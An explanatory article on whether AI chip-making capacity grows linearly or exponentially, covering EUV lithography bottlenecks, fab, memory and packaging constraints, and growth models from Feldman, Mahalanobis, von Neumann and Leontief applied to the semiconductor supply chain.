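# Does the capacity to build AI hardware grow linearly or exponentially?

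## What chip-making capacity is and how its growth is measured

AI chips are processors for training and running AI models, such as Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Chip-making capacity is the most AI chips, or the most computing power, that existing factories could make in a year. To raise it, companies have to build more factories, and other companies first have to make the machines that go into them. If those companies make the same number of machines every year, capacity grows linearly, by the same amount each year. If the machine-making industry itself grows in proportion to its size, capacity grows exponentially.

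Chip-making capacity is easy to confuse with installed computing power. Most published figures are for installed computing power, which can rise steeply while the factories that make the chips grow slowly.

### From mirrors to data centres

The supply chain for AI chips starts with companies that make optics, lasers and other precision parts. They sell to toolmakers, which build the machines used in chip factories. The most important toolmaker here is ASML, a Dutch company that makes lithography machines, which print circuit patterns with light. It is the only maker of extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns. ASML has 5,100 suppliers, according to its *Strategic report* for 2025, and some of their parts are very hard to make. Inside an EUV machine, laser pulses hit tiny droplets of tin up to 60,000 times a second, turning them into plasma that emits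 the light. Almost every material absorbs this light, so ASML and the German optics company ZEISS developed mirrors with more than 100 layers to guide it.

The machines go to fabs, the factories that make chips on wafers, which are silicon discs that hold many chips each. A fab deposits a layer of material on the wafer, coats it with a light-sensitive film, prints a pattern, etches away the excess and starts again on the next layer. Turning a wafer into finished chips can take six months. AI chips need leading-edge fabs, meaning here those with processes of 7 nanometres or below, and nearly all the supply comes from one company, TSMC in Taiwan. Such a fab costs tens of billions of dollars. It also requires know-how for getting enough good chips out of each wafer, which Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) say in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* is hard to replicate.

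SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron own most of the plants that make high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. TSMC joins the processor and memory into one unit, a step called advanced packaging. Server makers build these units into racks, which data centres house, power and cool.

Output can grow only as fast as the slowest of these links, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) by the research group Epoch AI. In the data behind Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), the slowest link shifted from packaging in late 2024 and early 2025 to memory later in 2025. Processor wafers were less of a constraint because the four leading US designers of AI chips used only about 11% of the world's leading-edge wafers and could get more by outbidding phone makers. Going from 11% of these wafers to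 all of them would increase their supply about ninefold, or a little over three doublings, and further growth would then require new capacity.

### Four quantities that are easy to mix up

Installed computing power is the total computing power of all AI chips in use. Analysts usually measure it in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a leading chip from 2022.

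Yearly chip output adds to that total after a delay. Epoch AI's figures record sales, and its *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) cautions that a chip sold may not yet be running. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the industry had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but only about 16 million were in operation if installation takes one quarter, and about 12 million if it takes two.

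Fab capacity is the number of wafers that fabs could process, normally per month. Chip output depends on how many wafers the fabs actually process, what share of them carry AI chips, how many working chips each wafer yields, and how powerful each chip is. Any of these can rise without a new fab. Fabs also don't always run at full capacity. TSMC puts its 2025 capacity at more than 17 million wafers, while its *Quarterly Management Report* (2026) shows shipments of about 15 million.

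The last quantity is the yearly output of fab machines, which adds to fab capacity. Few machines are retired, and about 95% of the systems that ASML has sold in the past 30 years are still in use. Capacity can also rise without new machines, as ASML has been upgrading machines that customers already own. Its current main EUV model processes 220 wafers an hour, 37% more than the model before it. New machines take time to add capacity. Manufacturing Dive reported that TSMC had finished the building for its second Arizona fab, planned to install machines there later in 2026, and expected high-volume production only in the second half of 2027.

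An estimate by the chip analyst Dylan Patel connects the four. He argued in a March 2026 podcast interview that ASML will be the main limit on AI computing power by 2030, and Kandek (2026) gives the arithmetic in notes on the interview. Making enough of Nvidia's Rubin chips to draw one gigawatt of electricity takes about 55,000 of the most advanced processor wafers, 6,000 slightly older ones and 170,000 memory wafers. These wafers need about 2 million passes through an EUV machine, a year's work for about 3.5 machines. Around 300 EUV machines are in use, and ASML ships about 70 a year.

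Now suppose that every EUV machine worked on AI chips and that ASML's output never changed. Today's 300 machines could make about 86 gigawatts of chips a year. Each year's 70 new machines would add another 20, so yearly chip output would run 86, 106, 126, 146: a straight line. Installed computing power would do something else. It would rise by 86 gigawatts in one year, 106 in the next and 126 in the one after, an addition that keeps getting bigger although the machine industry is standing still. In symbols, if K₀ is capacity at the start and a is the capacity that new machines add each year, then

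capacity after t years = K₀ + at

installed computing power after t years = S₀ + K₀t + ½at²

where S₀ is what was installed at the start. The squared term is why a chart of data centres can curve upwards with nothing compounding behind it.

The figure of 3.5 machines is a rough estimate. A machine rated at 220 wafers an hour could in theory make 1.9 million passes a year if it never stopped, so the estimate implies that machines in working fabs run at less than a third of their rating. A different figure would change the slope of the line, but growth would still be linear.

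### Kinds of growth, and a test for telling them apart

The growth rate is the yearly addition divided by the amount that already exists. In linear growth, the addition stays constant, so the growth rate falls. In polynomial growth, such as the squared term above, the addition rises, but the total rises faster in percentage terms, so the growth rate also falls. In exponential growth, the addition rises in proportion to the total, so the growth rate is constant and the total doubles in a fixed time, which is 3.8 years at 20% a year. In faster-than-exponential growth, the growth rate rises.

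The table starts each kind at 100 with the same first step, rounded to whole numbers.

| Kind of growth | Amount, years 0 to 4 | Yearly addition | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 100, 120, 140, 160, 180 | 20, 20, 20, 20 | 20%, 17%, 14%, 13% |
| Polynomial (quadratic) | 100, 120, 142, 166, 192 | 20, 22, 24, 26 | 20%, 18%, 17%, 16% |
| Exponential | 100, 120, 144, 173, 207 | 20, 24, 29, 35 | 20%, 20%, 20%, 20% |
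| Faster than exponential | 100, 120, 150, 195, 263 | 20, 30, 45, 68 | 20%, 25%, 30%, 35% |

"Exponential" therefore doesn't mean "fast". A quantity that grows by 1% a year is exponential, and a linear one can outrun it for decades. The test is whether the yearly addition rises in proportion to what already exists. Mathematically, one can write the addition as kxᵖ, where x is the existing amount and k is a constant. Growth is linear when p is 0, polynomial when p lies between 0 and 1, exponential when p is exactly 1, and faster than exponential when p is above 1. (In that last case the formula reaches infinity at a finite date, so any real process has to depart from it before then.)

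Rising annual additions don't by themselves show exponential growth, because the additions must also rise in proportion to total capacity. TSMC doesn't publish its packaging capacity, so Epoch AI uses outside estimates of 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023, 35,000 to 40,000 at the end of 2024, and 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025. At the midpoints of these ranges, TSMC would have added 23,000 wafers a month in 2024 and 32,500 in 2025, but the growth rate would have fallen from 159% to 87%, which is not exponential growth. If capacity was instead 16,000, 35,000 and 75,000, all within the ranges, the growth rate barely changed, from 119% to 114%. The estimates are therefore consistent with both a sharp fall in the growth rate and nearly exponential growth.

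Even exact figures would often leave the matter open. Compare two series over four years:

- 60, 75, 90, 105
- 60, 72, 86, 104

If two series start at 60, and one adds 15 a year while the other grows by 20% a year, the linear series stays slightly ahead for the first three years. In the third year they differ by about 1%, far less than the error in any estimate of the world's chip-making capacity. After five years the exponential series leads by 149 to 135, which careful measurement might detect. After ten years it leads by 372 to 210, a difference that would be clear without statistics.

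Real series are also bumpier than these, because each new fab adds a lot of capacity at once and chips arrive in generations. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the computing power added each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. It saw hints of a further slowdown, but they were not statistically significant and may have reflected only a lull between Nvidia's chip generations.

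When data on fab capacity covers only a few years, data on the production of fab machines can help show how capacity is growing. Fab capacity can't grow 20% a year for long unless the yearly output of fab machines also grows by about 20% a year, or the machines improve enough to make up the difference. If a toolmaker's output is flat and its machines aren't improving, that is evidence against exponential growth in fab capacity, even if chip sales have recently risen steeply.

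### What depends on the answer

Forecasts of AI progress usually include a forecast of computing power, which depends on a stated or unstated assumption about chip-making. The computing power used to train the most notable AI models has grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). An estimate in IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made* attributes about 40% of the growth in training compute to the use of more chips, and the rest to longer training runs and better chips. So far the leading developers have expanded faster than the chip industry by taking a larger share of the world's supply, but Epoch AI expects that they won't be able to do this for more than a few years. After that, their growth would depend much more directly on total production. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, written in 2025 to accompany a scenario of rapid AI progress, projects that chip production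 will grow 1.65-fold a year and chip efficiency 1.35-fold a year. If production instead rose by the first year's amount every year, it would be 2.95 times its starting level after three years, against 4.5 times with compounding. Over ten years, well past the forecast's end in 2027, the same two assumptions give 7.5 times and about 150 times. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, consider it plausible that AI progress will slow, hold its pace or accelerate dramatically by 2030, and chip supply is one of the factors that could determine which happens.

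Those who expect linear growth argue that every new fab has to wait for machines from a few toolmakers, who can build them only at a limited rate, so capacity rises by a roughly fixed amount each year. Those who expect exponential growth reply that machines and factories help make more machines and factories, so an industry that keeps reinvesting grows by a percentage each year. Others think the pace depends mainly on how quickly companies can find and train people to build and run the fabs and machines, as long as people still do that work.

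## The case for linear growth: each factory waits for machines made at a limited rate

In the simplest version of the linear case, ASML's yearly output of EUV machines never changes, so chip-making capacity grows by the same amount each year no matter how big the industry is.

### A chain of layers

The argument treats the industry as a chain of layers, in which each layer makes what the next one needs in order to expand. Toolmakers' machines add to fab capacity, and the fabs' chips add to installed computing power. Let m be the number of machines that toolmakers build in a year, c the yearly chip output that one machine supports, K fab capacity and S installed computing power. If fabs always run at full capacity and nothing wears out, then

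yearly change in K = cm

yearly change in S = K

If m is constant, these give the earlier formulas with a = cm, so fab capacity grows linearly and installed computing power grows quadratically.

Toolmakers can expand too, of course. Suppose that they raise their yearly output by b machines every year, so that m = m₀ + bt. Then

K = K₀ + cm₀t + ½cbt²

Fab capacity now grows as the square of time, and installed computing power grows as the cube. If the toolmakers' suppliers also expand by fixed steps, so that b rises steadily, fab capacity grows as the cube of time and installed computing power as the fourth power. Each further layer of suppliers that expands this way raises both exponents by one.

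The growth rate falls towards zero however many layers there are. A quantity that grows as tⁿ has a growth rate of n/t, so a cubic grows at 30% a year at year 10, 15% at year 20 and 6% at year 50. In the formula kxᵖ, p is 0 for a line, 1/2 for a square, 2/3 for a cube and (n − 1)/n in general. Each added layer brings p closer to 1, the value for exponential growth, but p never reaches it.

Growth through a long chain can still look exponential for many years. The table shows growth rates of fab capacity when every layer starts out adding 20% a year to the layer below it and the top layer never grows.

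| Layers above the fabs | Start | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (toolmakers) | 20% | 10% | 7% | 3% |
| 2 (and their suppliers) | 20% | 16% | 12% | 6% |
| 3 (and the suppliers' suppliers) | 20% | 19% | 16% | 9% |
| Exponential growth | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

With three layers, the growth rate drops by only about one percentage point in five years, which is too little to detect in any estimate of world fab capacity. If the chain had no end, growth would be exactly exponential, because the exponential function is the infinite sum 1 + x + x²/2 + x³/6 + … The linear view is therefore right only if the chain ends, fairly soon, in a layer that doesn't grow.

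### The arithmetic in gigawatts

Patel's figure of 3.5 EUV machines per gigawatt lets us put numbers into the model. A 3-nanometre wafer goes through about 70 rounds of lithography, about 20 of which need an EUV machine. These wafers account for 1.1 million of the 2 million EUV passes behind each gigawatt. Patel assumes that a machine handles roughly 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time, or about 590,000 passes a year.

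Suppose ASML makes 60 machines a year and all of them go to AI chips, while the machines already in use keep making chips for phones, PCs and everything else. Each year's new machines can then make 60 ÷ 3.5, or about 17, gigawatts of AI chips a year.

| Year | New machines at work | AI chips made that year | Installed computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 17 GW | 17 GW |
| 2 | 120 | 34 GW | 51 GW |
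| 3 | 180 | 51 GW | 103 GW |
| 4 | 240 | 69 GW | 171 GW |

Installed computing power rises tenfold in three years, but its yearly growth rate falls from 200% to 100% to 67%. The growth rate of yearly chip output also falls, from 100% to 50% to 33%.

Because chips eventually fail, installed computing power grows in a straighter line. If every chip ran for five years and then failed, the total would be the sum of the last five years' output, and after the fifth year it would grow linearly, by about 86 gigawatts a year. Patel thinks scarcity could keep old chips running for longer. The machines that make chips also wear out, though far more slowly. If an EUV machine lasted 30 years, an output of 60 a year would support at most 1,800 machines, and fab capacity would stop growing once there were that many.

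The assumption that every new machine works on AI chips is too generous, since the leading AI chip designers use only about a tenth of leading-edge wafers. If AI's share stays constant, AI chip output still grows linearly, but more slowly. If the share rises, output grows faster than fab capacity for a while, but the share can't go above 100%. Memory and packaging are already close to that ceiling. In 2025 the four largest designers used about 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, according to *Measured from the feed* (2026), a paper on AI-generated video. Making much more of either for AI therefore requires new factories.

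Patel thinks that processors, too, have little room left to grow by taking capacity from phone and PC makers. That is hard to reconcile with a share of about a tenth, but part of the difference may come from what each figure covers. AI chips are moving to 3-nanometre processes, and the interviewer, citing Patel's numbers, put Nvidia's share of 3-nanometre capacity at around 70% by 2027.

Patel also deliberately ignores improvements in the machines, and this simplification matters more for the shape of the curve. If each year's machines were 5% faster than the last year's, the yearly additions would be 17, 18, 19 and 20 gigawatts, and fab capacity would eventually grow by about 5% a year, which is exponential. Chips improve as well, so even if capacity grew linearly in gigawatts, it would grow faster than linearly in computing power. The computing power that fabs can make each year would grow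 linearly only if these improvements stopped compounding too.

### Why money might not buy more machines

A customer with enough money could presumably pay ASML to expand, and the sums suggest that someone would. Patel estimates that the 3.5 machines needed to make a gigawatt of chips cost about $1.2 billion, while the data centre that uses the chips costs about $50 billion. If machines are the limit, a buyer could pay several times the price for them with little effect on the total cost.

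Patel says ASML's suppliers can't expand quickly even if they want to. An EUV machine needs about 18 mirrors, and Patel guesses that ZEISS has fewer than a thousand people working on them, all highly specialised. Other companies and ASML subsidiaries make the light source and the moving stages in different countries, with their own supply chains. ASML then assembles the machine in the Netherlands, takes it apart, flies it to the customer, reassembles it and tests it, which takes many months.

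But Patel also says these companies haven't really tried to expand, because they have lived through several booms and busts and don't believe AI companies' demand forecasts. That weakens the case for linear growth, because the companies can change their minds much faster than they can overcome a shortage of mirror specialists.

*GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, represents this kind of limit as an extra cost for expanding quickly, rather than as a fixed number of machines. For ordinary capital goods, that cost rises with the square of the pace of expansion, so doubling the pace makes it four times as high. For computing hardware, it rises with the fourth power, so doubling the pace makes it 16 times as high. The fourth power is an assumption, and *GATE* describes exponents from 3 to 5 as reasonable. Such costs would make very fast growth extremely expensive, but they don't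 determine whether slower growth compounds.

Larger orders also take longer to fill. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) made this argument in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, an essay for a forecasting contest, when Nvidia was making the equivalent of about a million of its A100 chips a year. A customer can rent ten GPUs from a cloud company within seconds. A thousand take weeks or months because the cloud company has to buy and install them. A hundred thousand can take months or years because Nvidia has to get more capacity from TSMC. Ten million take three to five years because TSMC needs new fabs and the fabs need new machines. For a billion, the world would have to train more engineers and build more power plants, fabs, machines and tools for making those machines. Companies could do much of this at the same time, but they have to finish each tool before they can use it to make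 the next one.

Their main evidence is the chip shortage of 2020 to 2023. Carmakers buy only about 10% of all chips, mostly older types that are easier to make, yet the shortage cost them an estimated $210 billion in revenue in 2021. Chipmakers had strong reasons to expand quickly but took about three years to catch up. In late 2022, the wait for some chipmaking tools was still 24 to 30 months. The shortage is good evidence for a delay of several years but weaker evidence for linear growth, because an industry that reacts three years late can still expand in proportion to its size.

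Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, estimates that AI computing power has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. This is consistent with the argument of Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, who had estimated that Nvidia used only about 0.5% of leading-edge wafers and could in theory expand about a hundredfold by taking wafers from phones and laptops. Much of the later growth came from a larger share of the wafers and from better chips. Longer waits for new fabs and machines would matter more once AI chips could no longer take wafers from other products.

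According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, each tenfold increase in the scale of computing power adds about a year between starting a project and putting it to use. If every tenfold step had to wait for the previous one to finish, the growth rate would fall steadily, as in the layered model. The total would still eventually outgrow any straight line or fixed power of time.

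### What faster office work would change

AI might remove some of these delays by doing the engineering and planning itself. John Coleman, an engineer who develops AI systems for a Samsung fab in the United States, estimated the effect in a late 2025 post, *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing*. Coleman defines AGI (artificial general intelligence) as AI that can do all digital office work at ten times human speed. Coleman estimates that it would raise the growth of total chip-making capacity from 7% a year to between 8.4% and 9.1%, and the growth of leading-edge capacity from 14%, a projection by the industry association SEMI, to between 16.8% and 18.2%. Capable humanoid robots would hardly change these figures.

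Coleman has several reasons for expecting so little:

- **Machines.** Customers wait 12 to 18 months for an EUV machine. Assembly takes four or five months, or seven to nine with installation in the fab. Faster design work wouldn't let suppliers grind and test optics much sooner.
- **Yield**, the share of chips on a wafer that work. A wafer goes through thousands of steps, and a change at step 50 may cause a defect at step 350. Engineers can't predict all of these effects, so they have to run real wafers, find the faults and try again. One run can take months, and the whole process has taken leading-edge fabs one to two years. AI could analyse each run much faster but would still have to wait for the next one.
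- **Construction.** Building a fab takes 18 to 38 months depending on the country, and better planning might save three to six of them. Concrete needs about a month to reach full strength, and some equipment faults appear only after weeks or months of running.

Robots add little in a leading-edge fab because machines already do nearly all the work except maintenance and repair. Coleman doesn't consider technicians a hard limit either, since entry-level training can take as little as eight to ten weeks.

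All four estimates come from a single judgement, that AI would make growth 20–30% faster (7% × 1.2 = 8.4%, and 14% × 1.3 = 18.2%). Coleman calls this ultimately a guess, based on personal experience and on reading about how long fabs take to expand. Coleman also used the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 heavily for the research and writing. The post gives ASML's shipments as about 65 EUV machines a quarter in some places and about 65 a year in others. Only the yearly figure fits Patel's estimate of current output, about 70 a year. The inconsistency matters because Coleman would reconsider if AI helped ASML go from 65 machines to more than 200 a year within two years, and 65 a quarter is already 260 a year.

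The reasons are more persuasive than the percentages. Someone who works in a fab is well placed to know that solving yield problems requires real wafers, and AI that thinks faster doesn't make a wafer move through the fab faster. But the estimate covers only the next two to three years, when much of the new capacity will come from fabs already under construction. Over ten or fifteen years, AI could help design machines that are easier to make, or a different way of printing chips. Coleman lists a new kind of lithography among the things that would change the conclusion, but considers it implausible.

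### Who predicts a straight line

Hardly anyone seems to predict linear growth outright. *Scarcity of the EUV Lithography Machine, Infinite Demand*, by Kearl, an analyst at the energy-data company Enverus, comes closest. Kearl calls ASML's delivery schedule the main constraint on AI computing power and expects the pace of installation to set the slope of its growth well into the 2030s. Kearl argues that enough money can expand power, land and cooling, but that making more leading-edge wafers requires more EUV machines. Kearl gives the example of Meta, which is funding more than 7 gigawatts of power for a data centre in Louisiana. By Patel's figures, making enough Rubin chips to use 7 gigawatts would occupy about 25 EUV machines for a year. But Kearl doesn't predict that ASML's output will stay constant, so the growth needn't be linear.

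The others predict slow or limited growth rather than linear growth. Coleman estimates growth as a percentage, which compounds if it continues. At 18.2% a year, leading-edge capacity would double about every four years. If it instead rose by the first year's amount every year, the first doubling would take five and a half years and the second another eleven. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also use percentages. They gave a 90% chance that the production of wafers for AI could grow by 17% a year for 15 years if necessary, a 50% chance for 36% a year, and a 10% chance for 58%. Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt, in *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production*, estimate a ceiling on the total computing power that the industry could produce by 2034, but they attribute it to a shortage of skilled people and still consider a large expansion plausible.

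The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is more optimistic about the next few years. It concludes that chip production could support a training run in 2030 with 100,000 times the computing power used for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. Continuing the current growth rate until then would require only 10,000 times. Even if that is right, chip-making capacity could still be growing linearly, because the forecast is about the largest training runs, which can grow faster than the chip industry for a while.

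The linear case requires that the top layer of the chain not expand in proportion to its own size. That layer can still expand somewhat. The trade publication Bits&Chips describes the increase in ASML's manufacturing capacity as in full swing, and Patel expects ASML's output to go from about 70 EUV machines in 2026 to a little over 100 in 2030. If output then stayed at 100 a year, fab capacity would still grow linearly, but faster than before. If output kept rising by seven or eight machines a year, capacity would grow with the square of time. If it kept rising by 9% a year, capacity would grow exponentially. All three paths fit Patel's forecast for 2030, but by 2040 ASML would be making 100, 175 or about 240 machines a year.

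## The case for exponential growth: machines that make more machines

Those who expect exponential growth think the chain of suppliers has no top layer. ASML builds its machines with other machines, and ZEISS polishes mirrors with tools that another company made. The chain eventually loops back, because steelworks need electric motors and motor factories need steel. If these industries keep using part of their output to expand one another, growth compounds. Economists worked out the mathematics of such loops for whole economies, rather than for chips, between the 1920s and the 1950s.

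### The share that goes back to the machine makers

The simplest version is the Feldman–Mahalanobis model. The Soviet economist G. A. Feldman published it in *National Income and Its Growth* (1928), and the Indian statistician P. C. Mahalanobis arrived at it independently in the 1950s. The model's economy has two industries. One makes capital goods, which are the buildings, machines and equipment used to produce other things. The other uses them to make consumer goods. New capital goods can go to either industry but can't move afterwards; as Feldman put it, nobody can build a rolling mill with a weaving loom.

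Let I be the capital goods made in a year, which economists call investment. Let λ be the share of them that goes back to the industry that makes capital goods, and β the extra yearly output that each unit of new capital gives that industry. If β is 0.3, $100 million of new machines lets it make $30 million more capital goods every year from then on. The industry receives λI, so its output rises by β times that amount:

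next year's I = I + λβI = (1 + λβ)I

Repeating this step t times gives

I after t years = I₀(1 + λβ)ᵗ

where I₀ is output at the start. Katano, in *Some Characteristics of Professor Mahalanobis' Growth Model*, derives the same formula with other letters. The growth rate is λβ, whatever the size of the industry. The table shows the results when β is 0.3 and the industry starts out making 100 units a year.

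| λ | Growth rate | Capital goods made in years 0, 5 and 10 | Part that goes to the consumer industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100, 100, 100 | 100, 100, 100 |
| 0.3 | 9% | 100, 154, 237 | 70, 108, 166 |
| 0.6 | 18% | 100, 229, 523 | 40, 92, 209 |
| 1 | 30% | 100, 371, 1,379 | 0, 0, 0 |

When λ is 0, investment is constant and the consumer industry's capital grows linearly, by 100 units a year. This is the same as the simplest linear case if toolmakers and their suppliers are the capital-goods industry and fabs, their customers, are the consumer industry. Feldman also concluded that if the capital-goods industry stops growing, the growth rate of consumption falls every year. When λ is 1, growth reaches its maximum rate, β, but the consumer industry gets no new machines.

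To grow exponentially, the industry has to keep a constant share of its output rather than a constant amount. If it kept 30 units a year however much it made, its output would rise by 9 units a year, from 100 to 109, 118 and 127, and its customers' capital would grow as the square of time. By the time output reached 300, the 30 units would be only 10% of it, and the growth rate would have fallen from 9% to 3%.

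Reinvestment reduces deliveries at first. With λ at 0.3, customers get 70 units in the first year instead of 100. Their yearly deliveries don't exceed those without reinvestment (λ = 0) until the sixth year, and their total deliveries don't until the ninth. A buyer who needs as many chips as possible within five years might therefore prefer that toolmakers not reinvest.

The formula leaves out wear and tear, which the teaching note *Simple Equations of the Fel'dman Model* (2019) includes. If 5% of the capital wears out each year, the growth rate with λ at 0.3 is about 4% instead of 9%. If λ is below one sixth, the industry shrinks because it can't replace what wears out.

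### What happened when planners used the model

Feldman worked for Gosplan, the Soviet planning agency, and wanted to know how fast consumption could grow. In one example, each unit of capital yields 0.485 units of output a year. If a sixth of all capital is in the capital-goods industry, the economy can grow by 8.1% a year, and doubling that rate requires a third of all capital there. In *The Analytical Method of Constructing Perspective Plans* (1929), he applied the model to the first Five-Year Plan, which called for growth to rise from 7.5% a year to about 17%.

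The Soviet Union industrialised quickly, but it forced peasants into collective farms, with catastrophic loss of life. Its growth began to slow in the 1960s and dropped sharply after 1970. Economists still disagree about how much of the earlier growth came from putting heavy industry first.

India used the model for its Second Five Year Plan, which ran from 1956 to 1961. In *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, Mahalanobis recalls choosing λ so that national income would grow by about 5% a year. According to Katano, he had assumed a β of 0.20 for capital goods. His later figures, for the plan as carried out, give a β of 0.11 and a λ of 36%. With those values, the output of capital goods grows by 4% a year, compared with 7% if β is 0.20. Mahalanobis cautions that the two sets of figures aren't strictly comparable, because the government changed many targets after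 his first draft. With the later figures, the model gives a national income of 129.7 billion rupees for 1960–61, and the actual figure was 130.1 billion. This is a weak test of the model, because the later figures came from the same years.

The plan also ran short of things that the model leaves out. *The Indian and Chinese Growth Experience as Case Studies* (Saurabh, 1985) points out that the model implicitly assumes a large enough surplus of food and other goods that workers buy. India had no such surplus. An article in Scroll.in describes chronic food shortages and rising prices, which made industrial projects more expensive. The Planning Commission had to lower its physical targets, though it shifted money to protect the most important projects. India also ran low on foreign currency for imports, which the model excludes because it describes a closed economy.

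This doesn't refute the mathematics, but it does show that planners can raise λ and still get disappointing growth, either because β turns out lower than they expected or because the economy runs out of something the capital-goods industry can't make. Both could happen to a chip industry that tried to expand quickly.

### Industries that supply each other

A single capital-goods industry is a big simplification, because in reality thousands of industries depend on one another. Two are enough to show how that works. Suppose that in a year a parts plant makes enough parts to equip 0.5 new tool plants, and a tool plant makes enough tools to equip 0.32 new parts plants. With P parts plants and T tool plants,

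yearly change in T = 0.5P

yearly change in P = 0.32T

An industry might start with 100 parts plants and 125 tool plants. In a year, the parts plants equip 50 new tool plants and the tool plants equip 40 new parts plants, so both groups grow by 40%. Their proportions stay the same, so both grow by 40% again every year after that.

If both kinds of plant grow at the same rate g, the two equations become gT = 0.5P and gP = 0.32T. Multiplying them gives g² = 0.5 × 0.32 = 0.16, so g = √0.16 = 0.4. This rate is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix, or table of numbers, that describes which kind of plant equips which. When the plants are in the right proportions, multiplying their numbers by the matrix has the same effect as multiplying them all by 0.4.

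Now suppose that the number of parts plants stops growing at 100. They can still equip 50 tool plants a year, so the number of tool plants grows linearly, from 125 to 175, 225 and 275, and its growth rate falls from 40% to 29% to 22%. The layered chains in the linear case work the same way. No output goes back into the top layer, so the largest eigenvalue is zero and growth is polynomial, however many layers there are.

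A weak link in a closed loop slows growth, but growth remains exponential. Cutting the tool plants' contribution to a sixteenth, from 0.32 to 0.02, lowers the common growth rate only to a quarter, from 40% to √(0.5 × 0.02) = 10%. In a loop of four industries, the same cut to one link would only halve the rate. This is a strong argument for exponential growth over the long run, because growth becomes linear only if a link is exactly zero. It is less useful for forecasts over a decade, because a weak link can make growth very slow. At 3% a year, capacity takes more than 23 years to double.

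The mathematician John von Neumann first presented his analysis of the general case at Princeton in 1932. The English version, *A Model of General Economic Equilibrium* (von Neumann, 1945), covers any number of goods and any number of processes for making them. Each process uses up certain amounts of some goods and yields certain amounts of others one period later. A machine counts as an input at the start of the period and as an output, slightly more worn, at the end. The model divides longer processes into one-period stages, with half-finished goods in between.

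Suppose that every process in use expands by the same factor α each period. The economy can keep this up only if, for every good,

amount made ≥ α × amount used

because this period's output has to supply next period's larger input. The good in shortest supply therefore limits α. Von Neumann proved that, under his assumptions, the available processes determine a single value of α, which is also the highest that any mix of them can sustain. In the example of the two plants, α is 1.4. It can also be below 1, in which case the economy shrinks even if it reinvests everything.

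An economy's self-reproduction rate, also called the von Neumann growth rate, is the fastest it can grow with a given set of techniques if it reinvests all its output. An economy that consumes part of its output or has the wrong mix of industries will grow more slowly. The rate applies to the economy as a whole. QuantEcon's lecture notes *Von Neumann Growth Model (and a Generalization)* explain that an economy can split into smaller economies if it contains a group of industries that buy nothing from the rest. These smaller economies may have different growth rates.

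Von Neumann's processes were abstract, but the economist Wassily Leontief supplied a way to put numbers on them. In 1936 he published tables showing what American industries had bought from one another in 1919 and 1929. Dividing each purchase by the buyer's total output gives the amount of each input used per dollar of output, such as 10 cents of steel per dollar of machinery. Kurz and Salvadori, in *'Classical' Roots of Input-Output Analysis*, trace the idea of such tables back to the *Tableau économique*, a diagram of the flow of goods between farming and manufacturing that the French economist François Quesnay drew in 1758.

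To get a growth rate from the recipes, economists also need to know how much capital each industry uses and how fast it wears out. Take an economy with a single industry. For each dollar of output it uses up 50 cents of its own product and spends 10 cents replacing worn-out capital, which leaves 40 cents for expansion. If it needs one dollar of capital for each dollar of yearly output, it can grow by 40% a year. If it needs two dollars of capital, it can grow by 20%. With many industries, the calculation has the same form:

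x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here x lists the industries' outputs and g is their common growth rate. Per dollar of output, A gives the inputs used up, D the replacement of worn-out capital, and B the capital needed. If all the industries depend on one another and together make more than they use up, only one value of g gives a solution in which every output is positive. That value is the reciprocal of the largest eigenvalue of (1 − A − D)⁻¹B, where 1 is the identity matrix.

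*The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* (2026) applies this method to a US table of 398 industries and finds that a fully automated economy could double in about a year. The table still averages over many products, so it could miss a bottleneck as narrow as EUV mirrors. One commenter on the post suspected that leading-edge chips would be the main constraint. The author replied that chips are too small a part of the capital the economy needs, and that the economy could compensate for long delivery times by building more capacity. But the author hadn't studied the question in detail and granted that the table might hide a chip bottleneck within a larger industry.

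### What the models assume

These models all use fixed recipes. Von Neumann assumes that twice as many plants with twice the inputs make twice as much. If expansion gets harder as an industry grows, perhaps because mines have to dig poorer ore, β falls and growth slows. But growth slows to linear only if β halves every time output doubles, so that an industry ten times as large needs ten times as much new capital to add the same yearly output. Poorer ore alone is unlikely to have that effect, and *Part 1* estimates that it would slow growth only slightly. Recipes can also improve, and if they keep improving, growth is faster than exponential.

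The assumption that nothing scarce comes from outside the loop is harder to defend. Von Neumann lets labour and natural resources expand without limit, and Feldman assumes as many workers of every kind as the plan needs. Weitzman (1971), in *Shiftable Versus Non-Shiftable Capital*, thinks this roughly fitted the Soviet Union in the 1930s, when the countryside had surplus workers, but notes that nobody expects such a surplus to last for ever.

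The effect of a scarce outside input depends on how its supply grows. Suppose that every plant needs ten specialists to run it and that machines can't replace them:

- If there are 1,000 specialists and nobody trains more, growth stops at 100 plants.
- If schools train 100 more every year, the number of plants grows linearly, by 10 a year.
- If the number of specialists grows by 3% a year, the number of plants eventually grows by 3% a year too, however fast the plants could equip one another.

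If machines can do only part of the specialists' work, growth slows more gradually, through diminishing returns. If they can do all of it, the loop can produce its own labour too. That is why Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, conclude that fully automating production would dramatically raise the growth rate.

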